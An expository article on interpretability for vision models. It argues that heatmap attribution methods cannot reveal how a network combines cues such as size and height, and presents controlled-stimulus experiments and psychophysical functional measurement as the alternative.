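# Controlled-stimulus experiments as an alternative to heatmaps for explaining vision models

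## Heatmaps, cues and experiments on images

A heatmap, also called an attribution map or saliency map, gives each pixel or region of an image one score for its importance to a model's output on that image. Heatmaps are the usual way of explaining what a vision model does. An alternative is the controlled-stimulus experiment, in which the researcher alters one property of an image, holds the rest as steady as possible, and records how the model's output changes. Psychologists have long studied human sight this way, and over the past decade computer scientists have begun to run the same kind of experiment on artificial neural networks.

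A depth network takes a single photograph and estimates how far away each point in the scene is. Suppose the photograph shows a road, and the heatmap for the estimate highlights a car. The car evidently affected the estimate, but the heatmap doesn't show which of its properties the network used. A distant car differs from a near one in at least two ways: it looks smaller, and its wheels meet the road higher in the frame, closer to the horizon. Both properties belong to much the same pixels, so the highlighted car is consistent with a network that uses its size, its height in the frame, or both.

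Heatmaps made for real depth networks also leave unexplained how the network uses the pixels they highlight. Hu, Zhang and Okatani (2019), in *Visualization of Convolutional Neural Networks for Monocular Depth Estimation*, trained a second network to find the fewest pixels from which a depth network could still produce nearly the same depth map. In indoor photographs, the selected pixels covered whole small objects, not just their boundaries, and Hu and colleagues could only conjecture that the network recognised the objects and somehow used that. In one street scene, the method kept a guard rail and dropped the white line on the road, "for some reason". Van Dijk and de Croon (2019), in *How do neural networks see depth in single images?*, pasted cars into road photographs, varied their size and their height in the image separately, and found that the network's distance estimates followed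 height.

### What the models take in and put out

A model receives a digital image as a grid of numbers, usually three per pixel for red, green and blue. An image classifier learns from labelled examples to turn that grid into a list of probabilities, one for each class. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (Zeiler and Fergus, 2013) examines a classifier that takes an image of 224 by 224 pixels and returns 1,000 probabilities. It learned its classes, which include dog breeds and everyday objects, from 1.3 million labelled photographs.

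Different kinds of network can be classifiers. One kind, the convolutional network, slides small filters across the image. Each filter responds to one local pattern and produces a feature map, which records where that pattern occurs and how strongly. In Zeiler and Fergus's network, the first layer has 96 filters, each 7 by 7 pixels. Later layers apply further filters to the feature maps of earlier ones, so their units respond to larger and more complex patterns, up to dog faces and whole keyboards. The final layers convert these responses into class probabilities. A depth network can also use convolutional layers, but it outputs a distance for every pixel.

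A vision transformer cuts the image into patches and describes each patch as a list of numbers. For each patch, the self-attention layers then compute how much weight to give each of the other patches and update the patch's description with the weighted mixture. Two distant parts of an image can therefore affect each other within a single layer, whereas a convolutional filter covers only a small neighbourhood.

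A vision-language model (VLM) takes an image and a text prompt and answers in text. The prompt may be a question or a statement to judge. For example, *CueClash* (2026) tests spatial understanding by presenting a picture of several simple solids with a claim about their positions, which the VLM has to judge true or false. The experimenter gets words instead of the probabilities a classifier would give, and also has to control the phrasing of the prompt.

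### How researchers compute a heatmap

The oldest of the methods in common use takes a gradient, that is, the rate at which the output changes as each pixel changes. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, start from the fact that a class score $S_c$ is a complicated function of the image $I$, but that close to any one image a linear function approximates it:

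$$S_c(I) \approx w^{T} I + b$$

The vector $w$ holds the derivative of the score with respect to every pixel value. For each pixel, the heatmap shows the largest magnitude of these derivatives across the three colour channels. Computing the heatmap takes one backward pass through the network.

A popular variant, from *Grad-CAM* (2016), takes the derivatives at the last convolutional layer instead of at the pixels. It weights each feature map by its average derivative, adds the weighted maps together and keeps the positive part, which gives a coarse map of regions. Depth networks have no class score to differentiate, so *XD-RCDepth* (2025), which uses such maps to train a small depth network to imitate a larger one, takes the mean predicted depth over the image as the score. *Learning Quantifiable Visual Explanations Without Ground-Truth* (2026) describes attention rollout, a method for transformers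 that combines the attention weights of all layers to estimate how much each patch contributed to the output.

Occlusion produces a heatmap without derivatives. Zeiler and Fergus moved a grey square across a photograph and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. The heatmap shows how far that probability dropped. When the square hid a dog's face, the probability of "Pomeranian" fell sharply, and if the ball in the picture remained visible, the classifier predicted "tennis ball". The heatmap's appearance depends on the size of the square. *Grad-CAM* tests six sizes, from 10 by 10 to 90 by 90 pixels, and uses 35 by 35 as a compromise between sharpness and smoothness.

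Integrated Gradients repairs a fault in plain gradients. Imagine an output that rises from 0 to 1 as some input goes from 0 to 1, and then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, although the input is the entire reason why the output is 1. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, therefore choose a baseline $x'$, for images usually a black picture, and add up the gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the actual image $x$. The score of pixel $i$ is

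$$(x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

where $F$ is the network's output. The scores of all pixels sum to the difference between the output on the image and the output on the baseline. In practice 20 to 300 steps along the line approximate the integral well enough.

SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, borrows the Shapley value, a rule in game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. The players here are features of the input; for images these are often patches of neighbouring pixels. The method starts from the model's average output, reveals the features one after another, and credits each with the change that its arrival makes to the expected output. For most models the credit depends on the order of arrival, so SHAP averages over all orders:

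$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[f(S \cup \{i\}) - f(S)\bigr]$$

Here $F$ is the set of all features and $f(S)$ is the expected output when the model has only the features in $S$. The number of subsets doubles with every added feature, so software estimates the sum from a sample.

These methods can disagree even on a tiny problem. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a function that outputs the smaller of two numbers, where one number goes from 0 to 1 and the other from 0 to 3. Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to the number that ends at 1, while averaging over the orders in which the numbers can be changed gives half to each. They call the choice between these results "somewhat subjective". In *MAPS*, Muzellec, Alghetaa and colleagues (2025) compared twelve methods on photographs and found that maps from different methods applied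 to one network differed far more than maps from one method applied to separately trained copies of a network.

### Cues and combination rules

All of these methods hand out credit to places in the image. The question about the car concerns a cue: a property of an image that carries information about the answer. Several cues can share the same pixels, and one cue can spread over the whole picture. For judging depth in a single image, van Dijk and de Croon list eight cues from research on human vision:

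- position in the frame
- occlusion, where a nearer object hides part of a farther one
- texture density, which increases with distance
- linear perspective
- apparent size
- shading
- focus blur
- the bluish haze over very distant objects

Depth cues differ in the kind of information they carry. Occlusion, for instance, shows which of two objects is nearer but not how far away either one is.

A model that picks up several cues also needs a combination rule, a function that turns them into one response. A depth network might average the distances suggested by the car's size and by its height. It might instead report a distant car only when both cues agree, or use height and ignore size. Sundararajan and colleagues acknowledge that their work did not address interactions between input features or "the logic employed by the network", which is what a combination rule describes.

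Some engineers try to design networks that process visual cues separately. *Self-Supervised Perceptually Interpretable Monocular Depth Estimation* (2026) splits the image into perceptual components, estimates depth from each in its own branch, and merges the results. This helps with new networks, but a researcher studying an existing network has to infer its rule from its behavior, as researchers do with human vision.

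### Psychophysics

Psychophysics does this for people. *PsyPhy* (RichardWebster, Anthony and Scheirer, 2016) defines it as the quantitative study of the relationships between controlled stimuli and the behavioural responses they elicit. A typical experiment starts with a clear picture and blurs it in small steps. At each step the participant sees the blurred picture, then two others, and must choose the one that matches. The researcher plots the share of correct choices against the amount of blur and fits a smooth curve to the points. This is a psychometric curve, which plots response probability or accuracy against the strength of one image property. It shows the threshold at which recognition starts to fail.

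Controlling the stimulus allows a causal conclusion. If an experimenter changes only the blur in an image and a person or network then fails on it, the blur, or something else the blurring changed, caused the failure. Photographs from the web differ in lighting, viewpoint, background and many other ways, most of them unmeasured, so when a person or network fails on one, nobody can tell which difference was responsible. Accuracy over a large collection of such photographs has the same weakness.

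Vision scientists studied how people use size and height to judge distance well before anyone studied this in networks. van Dijk and de Croon describe an experiment in which people judged the distance of cubes of different sizes. Apparent size influenced the estimates even though the participants did not know the true sizes and could also see the cubes' height in the visual field. In another study, when the background resembled a ceiling, objects lower in the visual field looked farther away, the reverse of the usual effect. People evidently use both cues, and the effect of height depends on the surroundings.

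Networks are in several ways easier to test than people. They do not tire, and they do not learn from the test if their weights are fixed. RichardWebster and colleagues ran about 9 million altered photographs through five networks. Their 24 human participants did only five trials per type of alteration, to limit fatigue. In the harder task, the participants chose among three classes, while the networks chose among 1,000. Muzellec and colleagues needed about 36,000 human trials to map which regions people relied on in 40 images, using a method called Bubbles that shows a picture through small random openings.

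An ordinary classifier gives the same output each time it receives the same image, so repeating a trial adds no information and the variation has to come from new images. Altered images may also look unlike anything in the training data, and Sundararajan and colleagues point out that a score may then drop for that reason alone. Experimenters who blur or cut up photographs have to account for this as much as people who make heatmaps do.

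### From vision science to machines

At first, researchers who applied psychophysics to computer vision mostly wanted a human baseline. In 2000 Riesenhuber and Poggio compared people with HMAX, a computer model of the visual cortex, on a small set of computer-drawn objects. Other groups later used rendered images to compare the internal states of networks with recordings from primate brains.

*PsyPhy* turned the method into a general test for recognition networks. For each class, the software finds the image to which the network responds most strongly, so altering it can only lower the response or leave it unchanged. It then alters that image in up to 200 steps and plots accuracy at each step. RichardWebster and colleagues offered these curves mainly as a better way to evaluate networks than a single accuracy figure.

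Two years later, Richard Webster, Kwon and colleagues (2018) claimed that the curves can also serve as explanations. *Visual Psychophysics for Making Face Recognition Algorithms More Explainable* opens with the 2017 public demonstration of Apple's Face ID, which failed on stage and left outsiders guessing whether the lighting, the presenter's make-up or something else was the cause. The procedure first discards every person whom the system confuses with someone else, or fails to match, in unaltered photographs. It then degrades the remaining faces step by step, so that new errors result from the alteration. Richard Webster and colleagues expected their method to work alongside heatmaps and other explanation methods, not to replace them. In 2019, van Dijk and de Croon went a little further, writing that a collection of features to which a network is sensitive "is not an explanation of its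 behavior".

The method has since spread beyond image recognition. *Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) proposes using psychophysics to interpret how language models represent quantities. In *Evaluating Vision-Language Models for Image Quality Assessment using Psychophysical Data* (2026), Mehmood, Shah and colleagues had six VLMs compare pairs of images for contrast, colourfulness and overall preference, and found that none matched human judgements on all three.

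### Six designs

Experiments on vision models differ mainly in what the researcher does to the image.

- A cue-conflict image contains two cues that point to different answers, such as the outline of one animal and the skin texture of another, and the response shows which cue prevailed.
- Cue suppression weakens one cue while changing the others as little as possible, and the researcher measures how far accuracy falls.
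- Rearranging the parts of an image preserves the parts and destroys their layout, which tests whether the model uses configural information, the information carried by the arrangement.
- Graded changes move one property through a series of steps; *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models* (2026) varies an object's size, height in the frame and true depth in this way and tracks how often a VLM picks it as the closest.
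- Rendered scenes come from a graphics program, so the researcher knows the exact position of every object and can set cues that photographs tie together; *Disentangling Pictorial Cue Understanding from Language Bias in VLMs* (2026) controls nine depth cues singly and in pairs.
- A factorial design tests every combination of the chosen levels of two or more cues; *Seeing Right, Writing Wrong* (2026) crosses two conditions of size with two of height, in scenes where only occlusion reveals which shape is in front.

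## What a heatmap cannot express

Models that use the same cues but combine them by different rules can produce identical heatmaps. For example, let cue $a$ and cue $b$ each be absent (0) or present (1) in an image, and let $f(a,b)$ be a model's output. One model outputs 1 only if both cues are present ($a$ AND $b$). Another outputs 1 if at least one is present ($a$ OR $b$). A third outputs the average, $0.5a + 0.5b$.

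### Three rules with the same scores

All three models output 1 for an image with both cues and 0 for an image with neither. With two cues, SHAP has only two orders of arrival to average over, so the score of cue $a$ is

$$\phi_a = \tfrac{1}{2}\,[f(1,0) - f(0,0)] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,[f(1,1) - f(0,1)]$$

Under the AND rule, the first cue to arrive changes nothing, and the second raises the output from 0 to 1. Under the OR rule, the first cue raises the output from 0 to 1, and the second changes nothing. Each cue comes first in one order and second in the other, so it averages 0.5 under either rule. In the averaging model, each cue adds 0.5 in either order, so both cues score 0.5 in all three models.

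Integrated Gradients gives AND and OR the same scores when they are represented by the smooth functions $ab$ and $a + b - ab$. So does any other method that treats interchangeable cues alike and whose scores add up to the total change in output. For both rules, the total change is 1 and $a$ and $b$ are interchangeable, so each cue scores 1/2.

Occlusion removes one cue at a time and gives a different score for each of the three rules. Removing either cue lowers the output by 1 under AND and by 0.5 under averaging. Under OR the output doesn't change, because the other cue is still there. But these scores are ambiguous too. A model that ignores both cues would also score 0 for each. A model that outputs 1 for images with both cues and 0.5 for all others would score 0.5 for each, like the averaging model. To tell these two models apart, a researcher needs their responses to an image with neither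 cue.

With all four images, a single number separates the rules:

$$f(1,1) - f(1,0) - f(0,1) + f(0,0)$$

This contrast measures how much the effect of one cue changes when the other is present. It is zero if the two effects add, positive if each cue raises the output more when the other is present, and negative if one cue can substitute for the other.

| Rule | Neither cue | Only $a$ | Only $b$ | Both cues | SHAP scores | Loss from removing one cue | Contrast |
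|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $a$ AND $b$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 1 | 1 |
| $a$ OR $b$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0, 0 | −1 |
| $0.5a + 0.5b$ | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0 |

The four images make up the smallest possible factorial design, a kind of experiment that later sections describe in detail.

Choosing different scores would not help. *Sum-of-Parts* (You, Qu and colleagues, 2025) defines the insertion error for a set of features as the gap between the sum of their scores and the actual change in output when only those features are added to a blank input. In the two-cue example under the AND rule, the errors for $a$ alone, $b$ alone and both together are $|\alpha_a|$, $|\alpha_b|$ and $|1 - \alpha_a - \alpha_b|$, where $\alpha_a$ and $\alpha_b$ are the scores. These errors add up to at least 1 for any scores. For example, scores of 0.5 each give an error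 of 0.5 for each cue alone and none for the pair, while scores of 0 give no error for each cue alone and an error of 1 for the pair. The same minimum holds for OR, while the averaging model allows a total error of zero. In each case the smallest possible total error equals the size of the contrast.

You et al. prove a lower bound of this kind for a larger function, the sum of two products that share some features. In their calculations, the bound grew roughly exponentially with the number of features. They call the features "correlated", although the theorem concerns features that the function multiplies together, not features that tend to occur together in data.

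*Sum-of-Parts* addresses this by scoring groups of features. The AND rule needs one group, $\{a,b\}$, with a score of 1. The OR rule equals $a + b - ab$, so it needs a score of 1 for each cue and −1 for the pair. In general, a polynomial with $m$ terms needs at most $m$ groups for zero error. An explanation that scores overlapping groups can therefore express a combination rule, but an ordinary heatmap has only one number for each location.

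### Attributions for pairs

Several methods already score groups of features, and they are the best reply to the two-cue example. The Shapley interaction index computes the contrast above for two features. If the input has more, it repeats the calculation with every possible subset of the others present and takes a weighted average. It gives 1, −1 and 0 for the AND, OR and averaging models, so it distinguishes the three, which SHAP does not.

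An exact calculation is feasible only for a handful of features. An image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 196 patches of 16 by 16 pixels, and for each pair of patches there are $2^{194}$ subsets of the other 194. Software therefore has to sample from these subsets or take a shortcut.

*How does this interaction affect me?* (Tsang, Rambhatla and Liu, 2020) proposes such a shortcut, called Archipelago. It calculates the contrast for each pair of features in only two contexts, once with all other features as they are in the input and once with all of them replaced by a neutral baseline, such as a blank. It squares the two results and averages them. It then merges overlapping pairs, so if a cat's ear interacts with its nose, and the nose with the fur, the three become one group. Finally, it inserts each group into the baseline on its own and scores the group by how much the output changes.

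Tsang and colleagues separate detecting an interaction from scoring it, and they illustrate why with a text classifier that reads the words "bad" and "awful". Suppose either word alone lowers the sentiment score by 1, and both together also lower it by 1. The contrast is then −1 + 1 + 1 + 0 = +1. This correctly shows that the words interact, but a reader who took it for their joint effect, which is −1, would get the sign wrong.

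The number of runs grows with the square of the number of features. An image split into 196 patches has 19,110 pairs of patches, and Archipelago needs about 39,000 runs of the network to explain it. Individual pixels would form about 1.26 billion pairs. The shortcut also assumes that no larger group of features interacts only when some of them are shown and others are hidden.

In the two-cue example, Archipelago shows whether the cues interact but not how. It detects no interaction in the averaging model and scores each cue 0.5. In the AND and OR models the squared contrast is 1, so Archipelago merges the cues into one group, and inserting that group raises the output by 1 in both models. To tell these two models apart, a researcher would have to look at the contrast before squaring.

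### Several cues in the same pixels

Cues in an image often overlap, although the example has so far treated each one as a separate feature that a method can show or hide. A cat's outline shares its pixels with the texture of the fur, just as size and height shared the car's pixels in the road photograph.

Suppose cues $a$ and $b$ belong to the same region. Hiding the region removes both, so its score is $f(1,1) - f(0,0)$, which is 1 under all three rules. It is also 1 for a model that uses $a$ and ignores $b$. The score therefore doesn't show which cues matter or how the model combines them.

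A heatmap with single-pixel detail doesn't separate the cues either, because two networks that use different cues may still produce the same pattern inside the object. Credit along a cat's edge might reflect the outline or the fur texture, which also stops there. Credit around a car's wheels might reflect the car's height in the frame or its apparent size, since the point where the wheels meet the road is also one end of the distance that makes the car look large or small. Such patterns can still suggest a cue worth testing.

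Interaction attributions have the same problem, because their features are normally pixels, patches or segments of the image. An outline is an arrangement of many pixels, none of which means much alone, so a network that relied only on outlines would show strong interactions between pixels even though it had just one cue. The contrast between two patches also mixes the effects of several cues. For example, hiding the lower half of a car makes the visible part smaller, removes its contact with the road and takes away half of the texture.

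To measure the interaction between size and height, a researcher needs pictures of a large car and a small car, each placed once low in the frame and once high. The formula for the contrast works as well for these pictures as for hidden patches, since SHAP and the Shapley interaction index are not mathematically restricted to places in an image. But masking a single photograph cannot produce pictures in which one cue changes and the other stays fixed, so somebody has to make them.

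### Impossibility theorems

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) ask whether the score of one feature of one input reveals how the output changes when that feature changes slightly. For example, they ask whether increasing the feature raises the output or makes no difference. This is a more modest question than how a model combines its cues.

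The theorems cover attribution methods with two properties. A method is complete if the scores of all features add up to the difference between the output on the input $x$ and the average output on a baseline distribution $\mu$:

$$\sum_j \phi_j = f(x) - \mathbb{E}_{X \sim \mu}[f(X)]$$

The baseline may be the training data or a single input such as a black image. A method is linear if, for any additive model $f(x) = f_1(x_1) + \dots + f_p(x_p)$, it gives feature $j$ the score it would get if $f_j$ were the entire model. SHAP has both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients if the network meets mild smoothness conditions. The theorems don't cover plain gradients, which lack completeness. They also don't cover SmoothGrad, which averages the gradients over noisy copies of the input, or LIME, which fits a simple linear model to the outputs near that input.

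Bilodeau and colleagues treat the reading of an attribution as a hypothesis test. A user sees only the scores and must decide between two descriptions of the model's behaviour near $x$, say "rising" and "falling". Specificity is the probability that the user keeps the first description when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability that the user rejects it when the second is true. Both refer to the worst case over all models that fit the description. For any complete and linear method, and any way of reading the scores,

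$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}$$

Someone who tossed a coin without looking at the model would achieve equality. No reading of the scores can guarantee more than that.

The result assumes that the feature can vary continuously around its actual value and that part of the baseline lies outside the range the user is asking about. The class of possible models must also be rich enough that, whatever a model does within that range, the class includes models that do the same there and continue in straight-line segments outside it. Moderately sized neural networks with the common ReLU activation, which outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged, can meet this condition. Linear models can't, and for them the scores do reveal the behaviour.

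Models with a single feature show why the theorem holds. Let the baseline be 0 and the actual input 1, so that completeness fixes the score at $f(1) - f(0)$. One model's output starts at 1, falls to 0.5 halfway and climbs back to 1. A second model's output starts at 1, rises to 1.5 halfway and returns to 1. A third model's output is constant. All three get a score of 0, but near the actual input the first output is rising, the second is falling and the third is flat. The general proof similarly leaves the function unchanged near $x$ and tilts it farther away to produce any desired score.

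Bilodeau and colleagues also looked at averages, since a worst case need not be typical. For a simple family of polynomials with a randomly drawn coefficient, they prove that a complete and linear score has the wrong sign at least a quarter of the time. They then trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, five tabular and three image, and used the scores for 20 test examples per network to try to predict how the output would respond to changes in a feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every case. Gradients, SmoothGrad and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but on the images every method did about as well as guessing.

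The image results are weaker evidence against heatmaps than they seem. The features in that experiment were single pixels, ten sampled for each test, and few people use a heatmap to learn what one pixel does. The theorem, however, extends to groups of features.

The models that Bilodeau and colleagues construct to prove these theorems are additive within the range in question, so the difficulty there is the effect of each feature on its own. The difficulty in the AND and OR models is the interaction between the two cues. A method that falls outside the theorems, as plain gradients do for very small changes, could therefore still fail to convey a combination rule.

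The proposed remedy is to change the input and run the model again. For example, a user might want to know whether a 5% change in ten features, such as the pixels of a watermark, can move the output by more than 1%. If the output cannot change faster than the input, about 20,000 runs are enough to detect over 90% of the models that are sensitive in this way, with no false alarms. The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of features, which is a good reason to vary a few meaningful properties of an image instead of its pixels.

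### Tests with a known answer

The theorems leave open how well heatmaps work in practice. This is hard to check with ordinary networks, because nobody knows what the correct map would be. Researchers can instead randomise a network's weights and see whether its heatmaps change, as they should if they depend on what the network has learned. Adebayo and colleagues introduced such checks in 2018 and found that several popular methods failed them. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, reply that some of the failures may be artefacts of the tasks the networks were trained on. Even when a method passes these checks, its maps may still be wrong.

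Synthetic images allow a more direct test, because their makers know which parts contain the answer. Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, generated 10,000 scenes, each with 3 to 10 simple solids on a grey surface, and asked a network simple questions about them, such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" The network answered 98.2% of the nearly 40,000 simple questions correctly. For each correct answer, the researchers computed heatmaps and measured what share of the total score fell on the object the question was about.

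Layer-wise relevance propagation passes the output score back through the network, dividing it at each unit in proportion to the inputs' contributions. It put an average of 85% of the relevance on the right object, compared with 71% for Integrated Gradients and 49% for the plain gradient. Grad-CAM was among the worst of the ten methods. These figures somewhat overstate the methods' accuracy, because Arras and colleagues used the correct answers to choose each method's settings. Integrated Gradients reached 71% with the images' average colour as its baseline, but only 27% with the usual black baseline, and someone explaining an ordinary network has no correct answers to show them that black is a poor choice.

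Good methods can thus often find the right object, but in this test they cannot show which of its properties the network used, because the correct region is the whole object whether the question asks for its colour, material, shape or size. Arras and colleagues repeated the evaluation with colour questions alone, and the results of the three best methods rose by no more than two percentage points. They took this as evidence that the whole object is a fair standard for all the questions. Under that standard, a method could get full marks without indicating whether the network had used colour or shape.

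In *Sanity Simulations for Saliency Methods*, Kim, Plumb and Talwalkar (2021) built a test in which they could vary the rule that the network learns. Their images are black, 64 by 64 pixels, with up to three white objects in random places: a letter, a large box (10 by 10 pixels) and a small box (4 by 4). The letter can be A, B or absent, and each box can be present or absent, which makes twelve types of image. They labelled the images according to a chosen rule, trained a network on them, and checked on new images of every type that it had learned the rule almost perfectly.

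The experiment used seven rules. Two involved a single object. In one, the answer depended on whether the large box was present, and in the other, on which letter appeared. The other five involved several objects. One was an AND rule, where the answer was 1 only if both boxes were present. The other four were conditional. In one of these, the answer depended on the large box if the small box was present, and on the letter otherwise. A heatmap counted as successful if more than half of its total score fell on the relevant objects.

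On the two simple rules, most methods passed on average, but plain gradients and three related methods did not. Even here, the maps got worse as the picture contained more objects, whether or not the rule involved them. Every method did worse on the five complex rules. For these rules, the only method that passed on every type of image containing both relevant and irrelevant objects was a variant of layer-wise relevance propagation, and it did so only on the AND rule. Results were similar for larger networks and worse when photographs of baseball stadiums replaced the black background.

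Integrated Gradients was one of the better methods, yet in the examples that Kim and colleagues show, it highlights essentially every object under every rule, so a reader could not work out the rule from these maps. In one picture, the large box appears to matter most even for networks whose rule does not involve it.

Even perfect maps would not have been enough. When an image contains both boxes, the correct map marks both under the AND rule and under two of the conditional rules, so it cannot distinguish these three rules. When the small box is missing, the conditional rule above makes the answer depend on the letter. The correct map then marks only the letter. It cannot show that the letter matters only because the small box is absent, since a missing object has no pixels of its own to highlight. A researcher can avoid both problems by adding and removing the boxes and comparing the answers.

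In *FunnyBirds*, Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2023) similarly used drawings of birds from 50 artificial species, each with its own combination of beak, wings, feet, eyes and tail. They rendered 50,000 training images and 500 test images. Software can remove any part and render the bird again. The training set also included birds with missing parts, so removing a part does not produce an unfamiliar kind of image for the network, as placing a grey square over a photograph might.

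Hesse and colleagues evaluated 24 combinations of networks and explanation methods. To measure what they call correctness, they removed each part in turn, recorded how far the score for the correct species dropped, and compared the ranking of these drops with the ranking of the parts in the explanation. All the methods did poorly on this measure, tending to find the important areas but not their relative importance. The best overall result came from BagNet, a network that adds up evidence from small patches and so has a rule that a heatmap can represent. Hesse and colleagues suggest that a heatmap may be too crude a simplification for other networks.

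The test itself may also be part of the problem. It ranks parts by the effect of removing each one, which assumes that the network handles them separately. Hesse and colleagues acknowledge that this need not be true. In this dataset, several different subsets of parts can be enough to identify a species. If either the beak or the tail is enough for a network, removing only one changes little, so the test rates both as unimportant, as in the OR row of the table above. A heatmap that correctly highlighted both parts would then score worse. Removing the two parts together would expose the error, and the same software could also render a bird without both.

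## How responses reveal a combination rule

The contrast between four images shows whether two cues interact, but its value depends on the scale of the responses. Psychologists met this problem when studying how people combine several pieces of information into one judgement. From the early 1960s, the American psychologist Norman Anderson developed what he called functional measurement to deal with it.

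### Parallel lines

*Note on functional measurement and data analysis* (Anderson, 1977) divides the path from stimulus to response into three steps. A valuation function turns each physical stimulus into a subjective value, for example a weight in grams into a feeling of heaviness. An integration function combines the subjective values into one internal response. A response function then turns that response into the person's report, such as a number from 1 to 20. The integration function is the combination rule, but the researcher sees only the stimuli and the reports.

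To find the rule, the researcher crosses two cues in a factorial design and plots the responses. Suppose a depth network sees a car in three sizes, each at a lower and a higher position in the frame. If the network adds the effects of the two cues, its estimate for size $i$ and height $j$ is

$$r_{ij} = c + s_i + h_j$$

If the network adds the effects of size and height, a graph with size along the bottom and one line for each height will show parallel lines, $h_2 - h_1$ apart at every size. For instance, the estimates might be 10, 14 and 20 metres for the lower car and 16, 20 and 26 metres for the higher one. If the network multiplied the effects instead, the higher position might increase every estimate by half, to 15, 21 and 30 metres. The lines would then fan out, with the gap growing from 5 to 10 metres.

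By Anderson's parallelism theorem, the lines are parallel if the rule is additive, the response scale is linear, and the value of each stimulus does not depend on the other. Parallel lines therefore support all three conditions at once, although two failures could cancel out. For example, someone who multiplied two cues and reported the logarithm of the result would also produce parallel lines.

In an experiment by David Weiss, participants judged the average greyness of two grey chips, using either a rating scale or magnitude estimation, in which people choose numbers in proportion to what they perceive. When plotted, the ratings gave parallel lines and the magnitude estimates did not. Anderson concluded that people average the two greys and that the rating scale is the linear one. The psychophysicist S. S. Stevens, who had championed magnitude estimation, objected that the task imposed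 a bias. Anderson's best answer was that averaging, differencing and bisection tasks all led to the same scale of greyness, which would be an odd coincidence if the rule or the scale were wrong.

### A good fit does not show that cues add

Researchers often fit an additive model to their data and report how closely its predictions match. Anderson reanalysed five experiments to show why this is a poor test. In each, the lines deviated from parallel by more than chance would explain, yet the correlation between an additive model's predictions and the data was between 0.964 and 0.9997. For the magnitude estimates of greyness, the correlation was 0.983, although the vertical spread of the lines was more than twice as large at one end of the graph as at the other.

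The correlations are high because any sensible model predicts low responses to weak stimuli and high responses to strong ones. The interaction between cues is in the small part of the variation that an additive model leaves unexplained. An additive model fitted to the outputs of the AND rule (0, 0, 0 and 1) still reaches a correlation of 0.82 and gives each cue a weight of 0.5. It gives the same weights for the OR rule and for plain averaging. A regression without an interaction term treats the cues as additive, so its weights can't distinguish these three rules, and neither can the SHAP scores.

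Adding an interaction term and testing whether it differs from zero is better, but the result still needs interpretation. In one of the five experiments, people judged the heaviness of cylinders of different weights and sizes. A single outlying point made the interaction statistically significant, and Anderson attributed that point to people running out of numbers at the end of the scale. He criticises a loudness study by Curtis and Mullin for the opposite mistake, treating a non-significant interaction as proof of adding. Their estimate of the exponent in the response function, which would be 1 for a linear scale, had a 95% confidence interval from 0.93 to 2.03, so the data ruled out very little.

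### Weighting cues by reliability

If a model or a person averages two cues, statistics suggests what the weights should be. Suppose cues $A$ and $B$ each give an estimate of the same distance, and that their errors are independent, average out to zero and have variances $\text{var}_A$ and $\text{var}_B$. A weighted average with weights $w_A$ and $1 - w_A$ has the variance $w_A^2\,\text{var}_A + (1-w_A)^2\,\text{var}_B$. This is smallest when

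$$w_A = \frac{1/\text{var}_A}{1/\text{var}_A + 1/\text{var}_B}$$

A cue's reliability is $1/\text{var}$, so each weight is proportional to reliability. If the standard deviations of cues $A$ and $B$ are 1 and 2 metres, their variances are 1 and 4, their reliabilities are 1 and 0.25, and their weights are 0.8 and 0.2. When cue $A$ gives an estimate of 20 metres and cue $B$ gives 25, the best estimate is 21 metres. Its variance is 0.8, which is lower than either cue's alone.

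In 2002, Marc Ernst and Martin Banks tested this rule on four people who judged the height of a raised bar by sight, touch or both. The participants saw the bar as a three-dimensional pattern of dots, and force-feedback devices on the thumb and index finger simulated its edges. To make vision less reliable, the experimenters scattered the dots in depth by four different amounts.

They first measured the smallest height difference people could detect with each sense alone. For touch, this threshold was about 8.5% of the bar's height. For vision, it rose from 4% without noise to 20% with the most noise. Since a threshold is proportional to the standard deviation of the underlying estimate, the predicted weight for vision is about 0.8 without noise and about 0.15 with the most noise.

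The participants then saw and felt bars whose visible and felt heights differed by up to 6 millimetres and averaged 55 millimetres. No participant noticed the conflicts. They compared each bar with others whose two heights agreed, which showed how tall the conflicting bar seemed. For example, if vision indicated 58 millimetres, touch indicated 52, and the bar seemed as tall as a consistent one of 56.8, the weight of vision would be $(56.8 - 52)/(58 - 52) = 0.8$. The measured weight of vision fell as noise increased, much as predicted from the thresholds for the separate senses.

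With both senses, people also detected smaller differences than with either one alone, again about as predicted. This rules out the possibility that they simply switched between the senses from trial to trial. A person who relied on vision in 80% of trials and on touch in the rest would show roughly the same average weights. But if the standard deviations were 1 for vision and 2 for touch, switching would give a variance of 1.6, which is worse than the variance of 1 from using vision all the time.

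Yuille and Kersten (2026), in *Computer Vision and Its Relationship to Cognitive Science*, describe weighted averaging as a special case of optimal combination, in which the cues are independent and their errors follow a normal distribution. They call this weak coupling, as opposed to strong coupling, where the cues depend on each other and have to be interpreted together. Even a moderate correlation between the cues' errors can greatly change the best weights. If the errors in the example above had a correlation of 0.5, the best weights would be 1 and 0, and an ideal observer would ignore cue $B$.

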